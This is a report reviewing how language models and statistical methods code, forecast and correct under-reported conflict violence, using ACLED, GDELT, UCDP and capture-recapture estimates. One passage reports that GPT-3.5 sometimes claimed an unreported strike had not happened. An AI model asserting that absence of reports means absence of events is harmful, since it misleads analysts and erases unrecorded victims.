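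The regression was meant to show that the recent data contain a usable signal. In the least covered countries, which matter most to the argument, it only tied with a rule that always predicts escalation. Its predictions of escalation there were right 29 percent of the time, a small gain over the 25 percent of all cases that escalated.

The result for the most covered countries depends on five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases and was right in 115. The regression flagged all five escalations but also gave 17 false alarms, and missing one escalation would have lowered its score noticeably.

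The results by country are also evidence against coverage as the cause. Llama predicted escalation in all 30 cases for Israel, the most covered country, and did the same for Ukraine, Sudan, Mali, Haiti and Palestine in the middle group. It never predicted escalation for Lebanon, where eight cases escalated. Llama's answers seem to follow a country's reputation for violence more closely than the number of articles about it. Nemkova had no access to either model's training data and acknowledges that the study cannot establish the cause.

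The labels also have a reporting problem, because they come from ACLED. Suppose a war kills a steady average of 40 people every two weeks, each death is a separate event, and a dataset records all of them. The chance that a two-week count is more than 30 percent above the previous one is about 12 percent. If the dataset records only one death in ten, the chance is about 37 percent. Small recorded counts therefore produce many apparent escalations that did not happen and that no forecaster could predict.

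#### Why more evidence lowered the scores

Event counts lowered both models' overall F1 scores, but F1 can fall even when a model improves. When a quarter of cases escalate, a model can get a high F1 without any skill by always predicting escalation, and can lose points when it starts to tell cases apart. In the least covered group, the counts raised the share of Llama's alarms that were correct from 25 to 30 percent, even though its F1 fell. GPT-4o did get worse, and with the counts only 19 percent of its alarms in that group were correct, a lower share than if it had picked cases at random.

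The results also varied by country. In Myanmar, the least covered country, the counts raised Llama's F1 from 0.18 to 0.50 and GPT-4o's from 0.18 to 0.75, but Myanmar had only three escalations. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, both models' F1 fell to zero. The counts were also poor evidence, because they covered events instead of deaths and were older than the data the regression used.

In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) later gave the same two models much more information, including detailed ACLED statistics, economic indicators and the forecasts of two conventional models. Across 310 cases from five countries, Llama's F1 was 0.278 when it forecast immediately and 0.379 when the prompt required it to name its main source of uncertainty and then take a step suited to it, such as comparing sources that disagreed. In Myanmar, its F1 rose from 0 to 0.353.

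How a model uses evidence clearly matters, so Nemkova's earlier conclusion about evidence was too strong. But the improvement is modest. About 21 percent of the cases escalated, so always predicting escalation would have scored 0.347. Llama scored 0.338 when the researchers assigned the source of uncertainty at random, and the difference between that score and its score with a real diagnosis could be due to chance.

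### Sorting battles from attacks on civilians

A model can code reports without prior knowledge of the war, but it can still put an event in the wrong category. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested four small open models and two that they had trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED. Each model classified 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into ACLED's six event types. The table gives the results for Cameroon.

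| Model | All events labelled correctly | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians (of 339) | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles (of 362) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 62 (18.3%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69% | 35 (10.3%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 16 (4.7%) | 6 (1.7%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66% | 14 (4.1%) | 6 (1.7%) |
| AfroConfliBERT (trained on ACLED) | 94% | 2 (0.6%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| AfroConfliLLAMA (trained on ACLED) | 96% | 1 (0.3%) | 3 (0.8%) |

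Gemma labelled some battles as attacks on civilians, which would add 62 false attacks to 362 real ones, an increase of 17 percent. In Nigeria, it mislabelled 11 percent of battles this way. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt did not reliably reduce the error. With five examples, Llama's error rate for Cameroonian battles fell from 10 to under 4 percent, while OLMo's rose from 4 to 11 percent. Training on ACLED nearly eliminated the error.

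The small models were also sensitive to wording. When Muki and Owolabi inserted "unprovoked" into descriptions of Nigerian events, the category changed in 21 percent of 114 trials, compared with about 4 percent for neutral edits. The rate was 67 percent for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, but that figure comes from only six trials. The models trained on ACLED rarely changed their answers. Sensitivity to wording would carry a source's slant into the dataset, since a human rights group may call an attack unprovoked while the army calls it an operation.

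#### State forces and other armed groups

Muki and Owolabi report that training did not remove the bias between state and non-state actors. In Nigeria, both trained models labelled events involving state forces as attacks on civilians about 31 percentage points less often than events involving other groups. But this figure compares raw label rates, so a model that copied ACLED perfectly would show the same gap if ACLED recorded 20 percent of the events involving state forces as attacks on civilians and 51 percent of the others.

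Comparing error rates is a better test because it uses events that ACLED put in the same category. In Nigeria, AfroConfliBERT was 4 points less likely to recognise attacks on civilians by state forces than other attacks on civilians, which could be chance. AfroConfliLLAMA was 6.6 points less likely, which probably is not chance, and the untrained Mistral model was 22.5 points less likely. Training therefore removed much of the bias that can be measured with ACLED's labels. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT erred in the opposite direction and was more likely to mislabel events as attacks on civilians when state forces were involved.

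Testing a model against ACLED's labels cannot reveal bias that ACLED inherited from its sources. If soldiers kill villagers, the army says the dead were militants, and no one contradicts it, ACLED may record a battle. A model trained on ACLED learns to repeat this error and scores higher for it. The models were also given ACLED's own short descriptions, which its researchers wrote after deciding what had happened. News reports are longer and less consistent, so accuracy on them would probably be lower.

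### Accurate reading of incomplete news

Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, used GPT-4o mini to build a dataset of 78,685 events directly from 235,000 scanned Colombian newspaper articles on violence, which CINEP had collected between 1992 and 2022. In a manual check of 514 articles, the location was right in 98.6 percent and the number of victims was wrong in 10.3 percent, mostly in articles with several groups of victims.

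Anderson and colleagues then compared their events with the database of Colombia's Center for Historical Memory, which combines many sources. Only 6 to 10 percent of their events were also in the Center's database, and these made up 12 to 20 percent of the database. Some of the mismatch is unrelated to reporting, because the two lists cover different periods, with the Center's running from 1970 to 2012. They also matched events by month and approximate location, so some matches may be wrong or missing. Even so, the comparison shows that a reading accuracy of 98.6 percent is little evidence of completeness.

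Two of the researchers' choices probably made the gaps larger. They dropped articles that covered several incidents, because the model mixed up the details, and assumed that newspapers had also reported each incident separately. That is plausible for a massacre but less so for a killing in a remote village, which may get one line in a weekly roundup. The model also identified attackers better when the prompt asked whether the FARC was involved than when it asked who the attacker was, but naming a group in the prompt only works for groups the researchers already know about.

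Nobody has established how well models read reports in languages with little digital text. *LEMONADE* (2025) can be used to test this. It contains 39,786 events from 171 countries in 20 languages, based on ACLED data.

### Event data that language models write

Language models now produce event data for regular release. GENOME, for example, fills a gap that POLECAT left when it stopped receiving updates in 2024, according to Dell'Orto and Kommandeur. START, the University of Maryland consortium behind the Global Terrorism Database, tested software that groups news articles by attack and fills in the database's fields. The software was less accurate than people but reduced their workload. Models can also read material that few projects could afford to code by hand. *Digitizing and Generating Social Conflict Data with Artificial Intelligence* demonstrates this with history books on Latin America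 after 1492, Imperial Russia and Tokugawa Japan.

GDELT Cloud offers a comparison with the original GDELT. On 18 May 2026 a news site reported a Nigerian military statement that Nigerian and American forces had killed 20 Islamic State fighters near Metele, in the north-eastern state of Borno. The original GDELT coded this as a public statement by "Africa" and placed it in central Iraq. GDELT Cloud's model coded it as an armed clash in Metele between the Nigerian army and Islamic State, with 20 deaths and a confidence of 0.86.

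The new record is far better, but its death toll is one side's claim about the other side's losses, a kind of claim UCDP's staff treat with suspicion. The confidence score describes how clearly the sources support the coding, so it cannot show whether the dead were fighters.

The sources are the larger limitation. GDELT Cloud's *Methodology* (2026) acknowledges that its mix of news sources favours English-language and internationally indexed outlets, that some regions get too little coverage, and that its data carry this bias. GDELT Cloud has added selected Arabic and Chinese outlets.

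GDELT Cloud records events much faster than a human team, with half of its events appearing within 38 minutes of the article becoming available. It does not shorten the delay between an attack and the first article about it, which can be months in a place like El Fasher.

GDELT Cloud's daily index of geopolitical risk shows how thin the coverage is. The index withholds a country's figure on days with too few events to calculate it, which is better than publishing a zero. Only two countries had enough events on at least 90 of 107 days, and twelve had enough on most days.

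A change of model can also create a false trend. When GDELT Cloud replaced its event coder with a newer version, the two versions differed by more than 25 percent on about two thirds of its country series. Rerunning the same version has a much smaller effect. According to GDELT Cloud's *Event Coding*, coding 59 events three times changed their severity scores by about 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, although these events were outside its conflict category. GDELT Cloud marks the break between versions and calculates a separate baseline for each. A forecaster who missed the break and trained on the raw counts would see a false rise or fall in violence on the day of the upgrade, much as happened in ACLED's data for Togo when a source was added.

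### What applies to current models

The error rates in these studies should not be applied to models in use in late 2026. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, the models that misread Cameroonian battles had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and Nemkova's two models date from 2024. A current model with web search could look up an airstrike's death toll instead of guessing it from its training data.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested the leading models of March 2026 on the war in the Middle East that had begun a few weeks earlier, after the models' training ended. They chose 11 moments in the war's first days, gave the models only news published up to each one, and asked them 42 questions whose answers could later be checked. The models often reasoned well about incentives, supplies and economic effects, but were less reliable on politics involving many actors.

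The world's press followed that war hour by hour, and the researchers selected the news for the models, so the test shows what a good model can do with plenty of information. No published study appears to have compared current models on well-covered and poorly covered wars, with and without news search.

Nemkova's attention ratios limit what a model can find by searching the news. Myanmar has 0.29 English-language articles per recorded event. If each article describes one event, at least 71 percent of the events have no article, and a model that searches English-language news will find nothing about them however well it reads. Articles that cover several events would lower that share, and counting attacks that ACLED missed would raise it. Searching in Burmese would find more of the events.

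The gap in Turkish coverage that Steinert and Kazenwadel found would affect a search in Turkish in the same way, since Turkish-language sources contain almost nothing about deaths in Turkish strikes. A user who asks in Turkish may get a better answer if the model also searches in Kurdish, Arabic and English, which depends on how the system chooses its searches.

When GPT-3.5 found no reports of a strike, it sometimes answered that the strike had not happened. This is the same mistake as entering a zero for a grid cell that no reporter could reach. The answer "no reports found" would be accurate, and an analyst could then check whether anyone had been in a position to report.

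## Corrections that add sources or match lists

The simplest remedy for missing events is to read more sources, especially sources other than the news. UCDP already does some of this, and about 20 percent of its events for 2013 to 2016 came from non-media sources such as NGOs and international organisations.

Dietrich and Eck (2020), in *Known unknowns*, used UCDP's mix of media and non-media sources to work out what a dataset built only from news would miss. They found that the media severely under-report events in Africa, and that coverage also varies with a country's international trade and with local access to communication technology. The non-media sources contained a significant number of events that the news did not. But the comparison covers only events that reached UCDP through at least one of these sources, so an attack that no reporter or NGO heard about is not counted as missing.

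### Three trials of new sources

Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, tried three ways to find events that existing datasets lack. They first searched news agencies' photo and video archives, because agencies often film small protests without writing about them. The new events came to only about 1 percent of recorded unrest in Myanmar and 4 percent in Nicaragua.

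The second trial used local sources on violence in Israel and Palestine from 2000 to 2023, leaving out military operations. Three existing datasets together held 4,516 attacks, and a Hebrew news site, NGOs and government lists added 4,191 more. The existing datasets included 72 percent of the fatal attacks found but only 50 percent of the non-fatal ones, and almost none of the attacks with rocks. They also covered attacks by Palestinians more completely than attacks by Israelis. Several of the lists came from groups aligned with one side, so using only some of them would bias the data.

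In the third trial, seven freelance journalists reported every incident they heard about, whether or not they could have sold the story. Shaver and colleagues compared their reports with ACLED's records for the same countries and periods. The ranges reflect uncertainty about which reports matched an ACLED event.

| Country | Events the journalists reported | Of these, missing from ACLED | Events in ACLED |
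|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan (two journalists) | 184 | 113–140 | 587 |
| Zimbabwe (two journalists) | 31 | 18–20 | 24 |
| Peru | 34 | 19–21 | 169 |
| Mozambique | 18 | 4–9 | 30 |
| South Africa | 19 | 7–10 | 194 |

Two journalists hired in Pakistan found between 59 and 83 deaths in a month that were missing from ACLED, many of them in Balochistan, a remote province under tight army control. That is a large gain from hiring two people. But they could only record attacks they heard about, and one of them said that victims in remote rural areas often don't report what happened to them.

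New sources are very useful to a forecaster because they supply ordinary event records, with a date and a place, as quickly as the source can send them. There was no near-complete record against which to measure how much the journalists also missed.

### False rises from new sources

The cost of a new source is a jump in recorded violence that a model can mistake for an escalation, as in Togo.

ACLED (2023) calls such a jump an "artificial spike". Under its rules, when a source yields many events, ACLED codes the source's past reports before publishing any of them, first back to 2018 and later to the start of its coverage of the country. Until the second step is done, the false rise remains in the data but moves to the start of 2018. If the source's archive begins later than ACLED's coverage, the break is permanent.

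No single control variable can remove these breaks, according to ACLED, because ACLED does not add sources at random. It often adds one because violence is taking a new form that the old sources cover badly, so part of the rise may be real. Using a fixed list of sources doesn't solve the problem either, because the outlets' own coverage changes.

ACLED lost an important local partner in Nigeria in March 2025, when the United States cut its foreign aid. That November, it began publishing reports from local information networks, starting with events from September. In March 2026, it added at least 1,400 events from March to September 2025. Anyone forecasting Nigerian violence in the summer of 2025 therefore saw a false lull that no longer appears in the data.

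ACLED lists the sources of every event, so when it adds a new source, a modeller can build a second series from only the sources it used throughout the period. If violence rises in the full series but not in the second, the new source is the likely reason. The second series will miss events that only the new source reports, so it is better as a check on the full series than as a replacement.

### Merging datasets automatically

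A forecaster can also combine existing datasets, but it is difficult to recognise when two records describe the same attack. *Integrating Conflict Event Data* (Donnay, Dunford and colleagues, 2019) presents MELTT (Matching Event Data by Location, Time and Type), a method that automates this.

The user of the software *meltt* sets how many kilometres and days apart two records can be and still count as the same event. The user also writes a table that translates each dataset's categories into shared ones, from narrow to broad. The program then looks for records from different datasets that are within both limits and have compatible categories. If a record has several possible matches, the program picks the one whose categories match its own at the most detailed level.

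Donnay and colleagues merged UCDP GED, ACLED, the Social Conflict Analysis Database and the Global Terrorism Database for Nigeria in 2011, Libya in 2014 and South Sudan in 2015. The merged data were more complete than any one dataset. The Nigerian merge took seconds by computer and would have taken about 40 hours by hand, according to START's *MELTT tool aims to aid event-based quantitative research*. Donnay and colleagues also found that no single choice of limits for matching events merges the data perfectly.

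The right distance and time limits for matching records differ from place to place. In the invented village attack, UCDP might place the event at the centre of the province and ACLED in the provincial capital, 60 km away. With a limit of 4 km, the merged data would count the attack twice. A limit of 60 km would let the program match the two records. But in a city with two attacks a day, the program would find about ten candidates for every record if it also allowed two days on either side. Narrow limits therefore tend to double-count attacks in the countryside, where locations are vague, and wide limits tend to delete real attacks in cities.

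Users can check a sample of matches by hand, and *VEHICLE* (Mayer, Lawonn et al., 2021) presents a visual tool for reviewing them. *Integrating conflict data for enhanced analysis* (Douglas, Basel et al., 2024) uses both tools to merge data for fragile regions, including those the Famine Early Warning System monitors.

Datasets about the same conflict can have few events in common. *Linked Data on Geo-annotated Events and Use Cases* (2025) merged two collections of incidents from the war in Ukraine, one with 9,308 events and the other with 1,105. It found only 206 matching pairs, but it probably missed some because it required both events in a pair to have the same city and date.

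Merged data keep each event's cell and date, which a forecaster needs, but they are only as current as the slowest dataset, and GED appears once a year. Merging also cannot recover an attack that none of the datasets recorded.

### Estimating what no list contains

Multiple systems estimation uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases are on none of them. Biologists developed the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish and other animals. In HuffPost's *In Syria, Uncovering the Truth Behind a Number*, Patrick Ball compares the method to judging the size of a dark room by how often balls flying around inside it collide. The more often they collide, the smaller the room.

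Suppose one organisation has a list of 600 people killed in a province, another has a list of 400, and 240 names are on both. The first organisation therefore found 240 of the 400 people on the second list, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of everyone who was killed, its 600 names imply

600 ÷ 0.6 = 600 × 400 ÷ 240 = 1,000 deaths

The two lists together contain 760 different people, so about 240 deaths are on neither.

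Estimating the total number of people killed from the overlap between two lists relies on three assumptions. Being on one list must not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. On at least one of the lists, everyone who was killed must have had the same chance of appearing. And the researchers must have matched the names correctly.

Reporting bias breaks the first two assumptions. Suppose 1,500 people died, 1,000 of them in towns that both organisations can reach and 500 in mountains where neither has contacts. If the organisations independently find 60 and 40 percent of the deaths in the towns, they get the lists above, with 600 and 400 names and 240 in common, and an estimate of 1,000 deaths. Two independent lists of those sizes drawn from all 1,500 deaths would share only about 160 names. The usual margin of error, about 60 deaths either way, would not reflect the 500 missing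 deaths.

Shared sources cause the same error. In the earlier example of two datasets built from the same newspapers, each had 360 attacks and they shared 324. The formula gives 360 × 360 ÷ 324 = 400, which is the number of attacks the press reported, but the actual number was 1,000. Donnay and colleagues applied multiple systems estimation to their merged data and concluded that each of the four datasets had substantial gaps. Since all four rely heavily on news, the true gaps are probably larger than estimated.

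If two lists cover different places, the estimate is too high. In Pakistan, the journalists and ACLED shared between 44 and 71 events, which would imply about 1,500 to 2,500 events in the month. But Shaver's journalists covered Balochistan much better than ACLED did, which lowers the overlap. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If researchers recognise only 180 of the 240 shared names in the first example, because relatives and morgues spell them differently, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,333.

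#### Splitting the data and adding a third list

One remedy is to estimate deaths separately for each area or period. Suppose 600 people die in towns, where the two lists include 80 and 60 percent of the deaths, and 400 die in villages, where they include 30 and 10 percent.

| | Deaths | List A | List B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 600 | 480 | 360 | 288 | 600 |
| Villages | 400 | 120 | 40 | 12 | 400 |
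| Everything together | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 300 | 800 |

The separate estimates are correct, while the pooled estimate is a fifth too low. Estimating separately works only if the lists have some contacts in every area, since a list with no names from the mountains can't be used to estimate deaths there.

With a third list, researchers can measure how strongly the other two depend on each other. Suppose again that 1,500 people died and that lists A and B have 600 and 400 names, with 240 in common. This time, the groups that compiled A and B both have some contacts everywhere. List C comes from a group whose observers find a quarter of all deaths, regardless of where they happen or whether they are on list A or B.

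| | On list C | Not on list C |
|---|---|---|
| On A and B | 60 | 180 |
| On A only | 90 | 270 |
| On B only | 40 | 120 |
| On neither A nor B | 185 | unknown |

Among the people on list C, all four combinations are known, so the link between A and B can be calculated. It is (60 × 185) ÷ (90 × 40) = 3.08, meaning that being on A roughly triples a person's odds of being on B. If the link is equally strong among people who are not on C, the unknown number is

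3.08 × 270 × 120 ÷ 180 = 555

The three lists contain 945 different people, so the estimated total is 1,500, which matches the true total. With four or more lists, researchers can allow for more complicated links between them, and they often average the results of several models.

Matching becomes harder with each added list. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, from Ball's Human Rights Data Analysis Group, explains how the group combines pairs of similar records into clusters. The simplest rule treats records A, B and C as the same person if A matches B and B matches C. This can link people who merely have similar names, so the group usually uses a stricter method.

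### Syria, Colombia, Khartoum and Gaza

In the group's Syrian data, changes in the records often followed changes in documentation, and the place that appeared most violent depended on the list. Price, Gohdes and Ball (2014) report that the Syrian government's records, which end in March 2012, had the most killings in Homs, while those of the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, which run to April 2013, had the most in Rural Damascus. The different periods may explain part of this discrepancy.

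The 2014 count identified 191,369 people killed, more than twice the 92,901 in the previous report. Such a count can be too high as well as too low. The group warned in its earlier Syrian report of undetected duplicates and of records of people who later turned out to be alive or had not died in the war. The largest estimate of such inaccurate records was 1,000, much smaller than the number of deaths that were probably missing. Before the modelling, Ball guessed that the true total might be about double the documented one.

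Price, Gohdes and Ball (2016) matched four lists and found 12,270 documented deaths in detention in Syria between March 2011 and December 2015. They estimated the total, including undocumented deaths, at 17,723. They put the undocumented share at about 25 percent, but those two totals imply 31 percent.

Colombian trade unionists are better documented because unions keep track of their members. Even so, Vesco and colleagues cite an estimate by Guzmán and colleagues that up to 30 percent of killings of unionists between 1999 and 2008 went unreported. The share is likely to be larger for farmers who have no organisation to keep track of them.

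The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine has used the method during two recent wars. It estimated over 26,000 violent deaths in Khartoum state from the overlap between two surveys and a collection of social-media obituaries. For Gaza, a team led by Zeina Jamaluddine matched hospital lists, an online survey by the health ministry and social-media obituaries. In January 2025, *The Lancet* published the team's estimate of 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, with a range of 55,298 to 78,525, compared with the ministry's count of 37,877.

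A later, independent household survey led by Michael Spagat estimated 75,200 violent deaths in Gaza by 5 January 2025, when the ministry's count was nearly 46,000. If the ministry was still missing the same share of deaths, the true total would have been about 78,000, close to the survey's figure. However, both methods may miss families with no survivors, because nobody is left to post an obituary or answer a survey.

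### A check against a near-complete register

The best way to test an estimate of war deaths is to compare it with a register later found to be nearly complete. The Humanitarian Law Centre in Belgrade compiled such a register for Kosovo, the Kosovo Memory Book, which Vesco and colleagues say contains nearly all the deaths in the war. It lists 13,535 people who died or disappeared between 1998 and 2000, of whom 10,812 were Albanians.

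In 2002, long before the register was finished, Ball and several colleagues used multiple systems estimation to estimate that 10,356 Kosovo Albanians died between late March and June 1999, with a range of 9,002 to 12,122. The estimate was probably too high, because it would leave only about 450 of the register's Albanian deaths for the rest of the three years, and the fighting in 1998 alone killed more people than that. The bottom of the range would leave about 1,800, which is more plausible.

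Even so, the estimate was much closer than the raw lists, which held about 4,400 names. But Kosovo was a favourable case because it is small, the war there was short, and investigators had access to the whole territory as soon as the war ended.

The lists of the dead at Srebrenica in Bosnia overlapped almost perfectly. HRDAG accepts a simple two-list estimate in this case because the error from ignoring dependence between the lists was very small relative to the total. It considers two lists inadequate in most other cases.

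### Why critics distrust the estimates

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) raises the most serious objection. Every estimate needs an assumption that cannot be tested with the lists, and models with different assumptions can fit the lists equally well but give very different totals.

The calculation in the three-list example assumed that the link between A and B is as strong among people who are not on C as among people who are. If it is twice as strong among people not on C, 1,110 people are missing and the total is 2,055. If it is half as strong, about 280 are missing and the total is about 1,220. All three assumptions fit the seven known numbers exactly, so no statistical test can show which is right. The paper recommends that researchers state the assumption and justify it from what they know about the lists, and that they publish no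 estimate if they can't.

The best-known dispute is over the death toll in Peru. The country's truth commission estimated in 2003 that about 69,000 people died in the conflict between 1980 and 2000, and attributed more of the deaths to the Shining Path guerrillas than to the state. Silvio Rendon reanalysed the commission's data in 2019 and estimated about 48,000 deaths, attributing more of them to the state than to the Shining Path. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) used newer methods and an extra list, and estimated about 58,000. These analyses used much the same records, but their estimates differ by up to 21,000 deaths, far more than the margins of error usually given for such estimates.

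Using the raw count also means assuming that nobody is missing, which is nearly always the worst assumption available. The Kosovo case supports this. Newer models relax some of the older assumptions. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) develops a model for many lists that allows people's chances of being listed to differ. But no model can recover deaths in places that none of the lists reaches, which is where forecasters most need help.

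### What a forecaster can do with an estimate

Multiple systems estimation works for provinces and years but fails for grid cells and months. If one list has the names of six people killed in a cell and another has four, the estimate is 24 deaths if the lists share one name, 12 if they share two, and 8 if they share three. If they share none, there is no estimate. Most cells have fewer deaths than in this example.

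A forecaster could still use the provincial estimate to scale up the records. In the first example, 1,000 estimated deaths and 760 recorded ones imply a factor of 1.32. Multiplying every cell by this factor assumes that the same share of deaths is missing everywhere in the province, which is rarely true. It also leaves recorded zeros at zero, as the simplest nowcast does.

Delay is less of a problem than it used to be. The Khartoum and Gaza estimates each appeared about half a year after the period they covered, whereas the Kosovo register took over a decade. A six-month delay is too long for a monthly forecast but short enough to correct the labels used to train next year's model. The method also needs lists of names, or events detailed enough to match, and in many wars only one organisation collects them.

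### Fires and damage seen from space

Satellites provide a record that does not depend on journalists. Sensors built to find wildfires detect unusual heat almost everywhere on Earth several times a day, at a resolution of a few hundred metres, and the data are available within hours. Shaver and colleagues cite Solstad (2023), who used these data to track the war in Ukraine. Analysts can also find damaged buildings by comparing radar or optical images from before and after an attack.

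Satellite data is much finer than a 55 km grid cell and arrives faster than any news-based dataset. Cutting the phone network or expelling reporters does not affect it, so it could have shown burning villages in places where ACLED had no sources.

The main difficulty is that most fires have nothing to do with war. Farmers burn fields, often in the same dry months in which armies move. Suppose a cell normally has four detected fires in a given month, and a raid that burns a village adds four more. An alarm set at eight fires would catch the raid 55 percent of the time. It would also go off in 5 percent of peaceful cells with the same normal rate, or about 500 false alarms a month across 10,000 such cells. Real fires cluster more than this calculation assumes, so the true number of false alarms would probably be higher. In Ukraine the signal is stronger because both armies fire large amounts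 of artillery along a known front.

Clouds can hide fires for days, though radar can penetrate them. No sensor shows who set a fire or how many people died in it. Satellites also miss most killings with rifles or machetes, deaths in prison, and abductions. A model trained on fire data would therefore underestimate the risk from gunmen on motorcycles relative to armies with artillery and aircraft.

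Some satellite evidence also depends on the news. Heat sensors cover every district, but the sharpest images, such as those that showed bodies at El Fasher, cover small areas, so analysts have to choose where to look. They were already watching El Fasher because of the siege. A village that has never been in the news is unlikely to get the same attention.

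## Corrections that model the reporting process

Matching lists gives a total for a province and a year, but a forecaster needs the risk of violence for each district and month. A *misclassification model* estimates this risk together with the chance that violence goes unrecorded.

### One source and an unknown miss rate

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a district has any violence in a month, the simplest version is

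P(the dataset shows violence) = (1 − a) × P(violence)

where the *miss rate* a is the share of violent months that the dataset shows as peaceful. The chance of violence depends on the district's features through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, usually a logistic or probit curve. The formula assumes that the dataset never invents violence.

If we knew a, the share of violent months that the dataset misses, we could divide the recorded rate of violence by 1 − a to get the true rate. The records alone give only the product of the true rate and 1 − a, so a has to be estimated from the shape of the curve relating recorded violence to risk. If the dataset misses 30 percent of violent months, the curve levels off at 70 percent in the most dangerous districts instead of approaching 100. But few districts are violent nearly every month, so the data rarely show where the curve levels off.

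The lower part of the curve reveals almost nothing about a. Suppose three types of district differ by equal steps in one feature.

| | Calm | Middle | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months with recorded violence | 1.8% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Months with actual violence if a = 0 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Months with actual violence if a = 0.5 | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.5% |

A logistic curve fits either set of actual rates. The two curves predict recorded rates that differ by at most about 0.01 percentage points, so telling the curves apart would take millions of observations.

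*Two Wrongs Make a Right* (Cook, Blas and colleagues, 2017) quotes a statistics textbook's statement that such parameters "may be identified theoretically but not in any practical sense". When a one-source model also allowed for false events, it failed to reach a solution in about 80 percent of simulated runs.

Correcting for missed events is harder if the miss rate, like the risk of violence, depends on the model's features. A road may bring armed men or reporters, and one set of records can't separate the two effects. The model then needs a variable that affects reporting but not violence. Cook and colleagues give the distance to a news agency's office as an example, but rebels may prefer to fight far from the cities where agencies have offices.

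An audit would measure the miss rate directly. If investigators visited randomly chosen districts and found that violence had occurred in 50 district-months, of which the dataset recorded 15, the miss rate would be about 70 percent, give or take 13 points. Such audits are rarely possible during a war.

### Two sources at once

Many datasets record which news agency reported each event, but modellers usually merge the agencies into one record, which discards the information needed to estimate the miss rates. Cook and colleagues keep two agencies separate and give each its own miss rate, a₁ and a₂. Each month has four possible outcomes, where F is the chance of violence. The last column assumes 1,000 months, 400 of them violent, and miss rates of 0.35 and 0.2.

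| Who reports violence | Chance | Expected months |
|---|---|---|
| Both agencies | (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)F | 208 |
| Only the first | (1 − a₁)a₂F | 52 |
| Only the second | a₁(1 − a₂)F | 112 |
| Neither | 1 − F + a₁a₂F | 628 |

The second agency reports violence in 320 months, and the first reports it in 208 of those, or 65 percent. At that rate, the first agency's 260 months correspond to 260 ÷ 0.65 = 400 violent months. The two agencies together report 372, so violence went unreported in 28 of the 628 months when neither reported any. Multiple systems estimation uses the same logic, but the model also estimates how violence and each agency's miss rate depend on a district's features, so it can estimate the risk for a district where neither agency has ever reported anything.

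The estimator assumes that, given the features, one agency's chance of reporting an event does not depend on whether the other reports it. It also assumes that neither agency reports violence that did not happen.

#### Low and severe miss rates

Cook and colleagues tested the estimator on 1,000 simulated datasets with miss rates of 0.35 and 0.2. Bagozzi, Brandt and colleagues repeated the test in *Supplemental Appendix for The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias* and added two harder cases. They also corrected the published likelihood formula, which had two exponents in the wrong places, so implementations should use their version.

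The table gives the average estimate of an effect whose true size is 1, with the standard deviation across the simulated datasets in brackets.

| Model | Miss rates 0.35 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.85 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.95 (0.07) | 0.93 (0.07) | 0.53 (0.07) |
| Merged sources, constant miss rate | 1.03 (0.11) | 1.03 (0.12) | 12.9 (322) |
| Merged sources, miss rate depends on features | 2.39 (9.3) | 2.14 (8.4) | 3.29 (15.7) |
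| Two sources, constant miss rates | 1.01 (0.08) | 1.01 (0.09) | 1.12 (0.51) |
| Two sources, miss rates depend on features | 1.01 (0.08) | 0.97 (0.12) | 1.16 (1.20) |

The first two cases are easy. When the agencies' miss rates are 0.35 and 0.2, only 7 percent of violent months go unrecorded by both, and even the uncorrected model is nearly right. When the rates are 0.85 and 0.9, which is closer to the situation in a remote war, about 77 percent go unrecorded by both. The uncorrected model then finds about half the true effect, and the merged-source models fail.

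The two-source models overstate the effect by 12 to 16 percent on average in the severe case, and the estimate from any single dataset can be much further off. The version with constant miss rates gives estimates that are typically off by 0.27, compared with 0.47 without correction. The version whose miss rates depend on features is typically off by 0.53, worse than no correction. Bagozzi and colleagues therefore suggest the constant version when both sources are poor.

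The constant version suits Cook and colleagues' simulation because the simulated miss rates were constant. Under reporting bias, miss rates vary with roads, phones and governments. In another of their experiments, the miss rates averaged about 35 and 20 percent but depended on the features, and the uncorrected model's confidence intervals never contained the true effect. The flexible version is the right one for biased data, but it needs better sources than are usually available for a remote war.

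### Repression in Africa and attacks in Colombia

Bagozzi and colleagues applied the estimator to government repression in Africa in 2012 and 2013. They used reports from the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse in two datasets, the human-coded SCAD and the machine-coded ICEWS. Each of the 1,092 observations was one country in one month.

With constant miss rates, richer countries looked as repressive as poorer ones in SCAD and more repressive in ICEWS. When the miss rates could depend on income, population, democracy and the amount of other news from the country, richer countries looked less repressive in both datasets. The estimates probably changed because the agencies miss less in richer countries. The correlation between the predictions and an independent human rights score also strengthened, from 0.54 to 0.59 for SCAD and from 0.52 to 0.59 for ICEWS.

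The overlap between the two agencies' reports implies about 160 months of repression in SCAD and about 460 in ICEWS, although both datasets draw on the same two agencies, countries and years. ICEWS divides repression into finer categories, which may explain part of the gap. It probably also contains more false events. The estimator assumes every record is real, so a false event recorded under only one agency lowers the overlap and is counted as an event the other agency missed.

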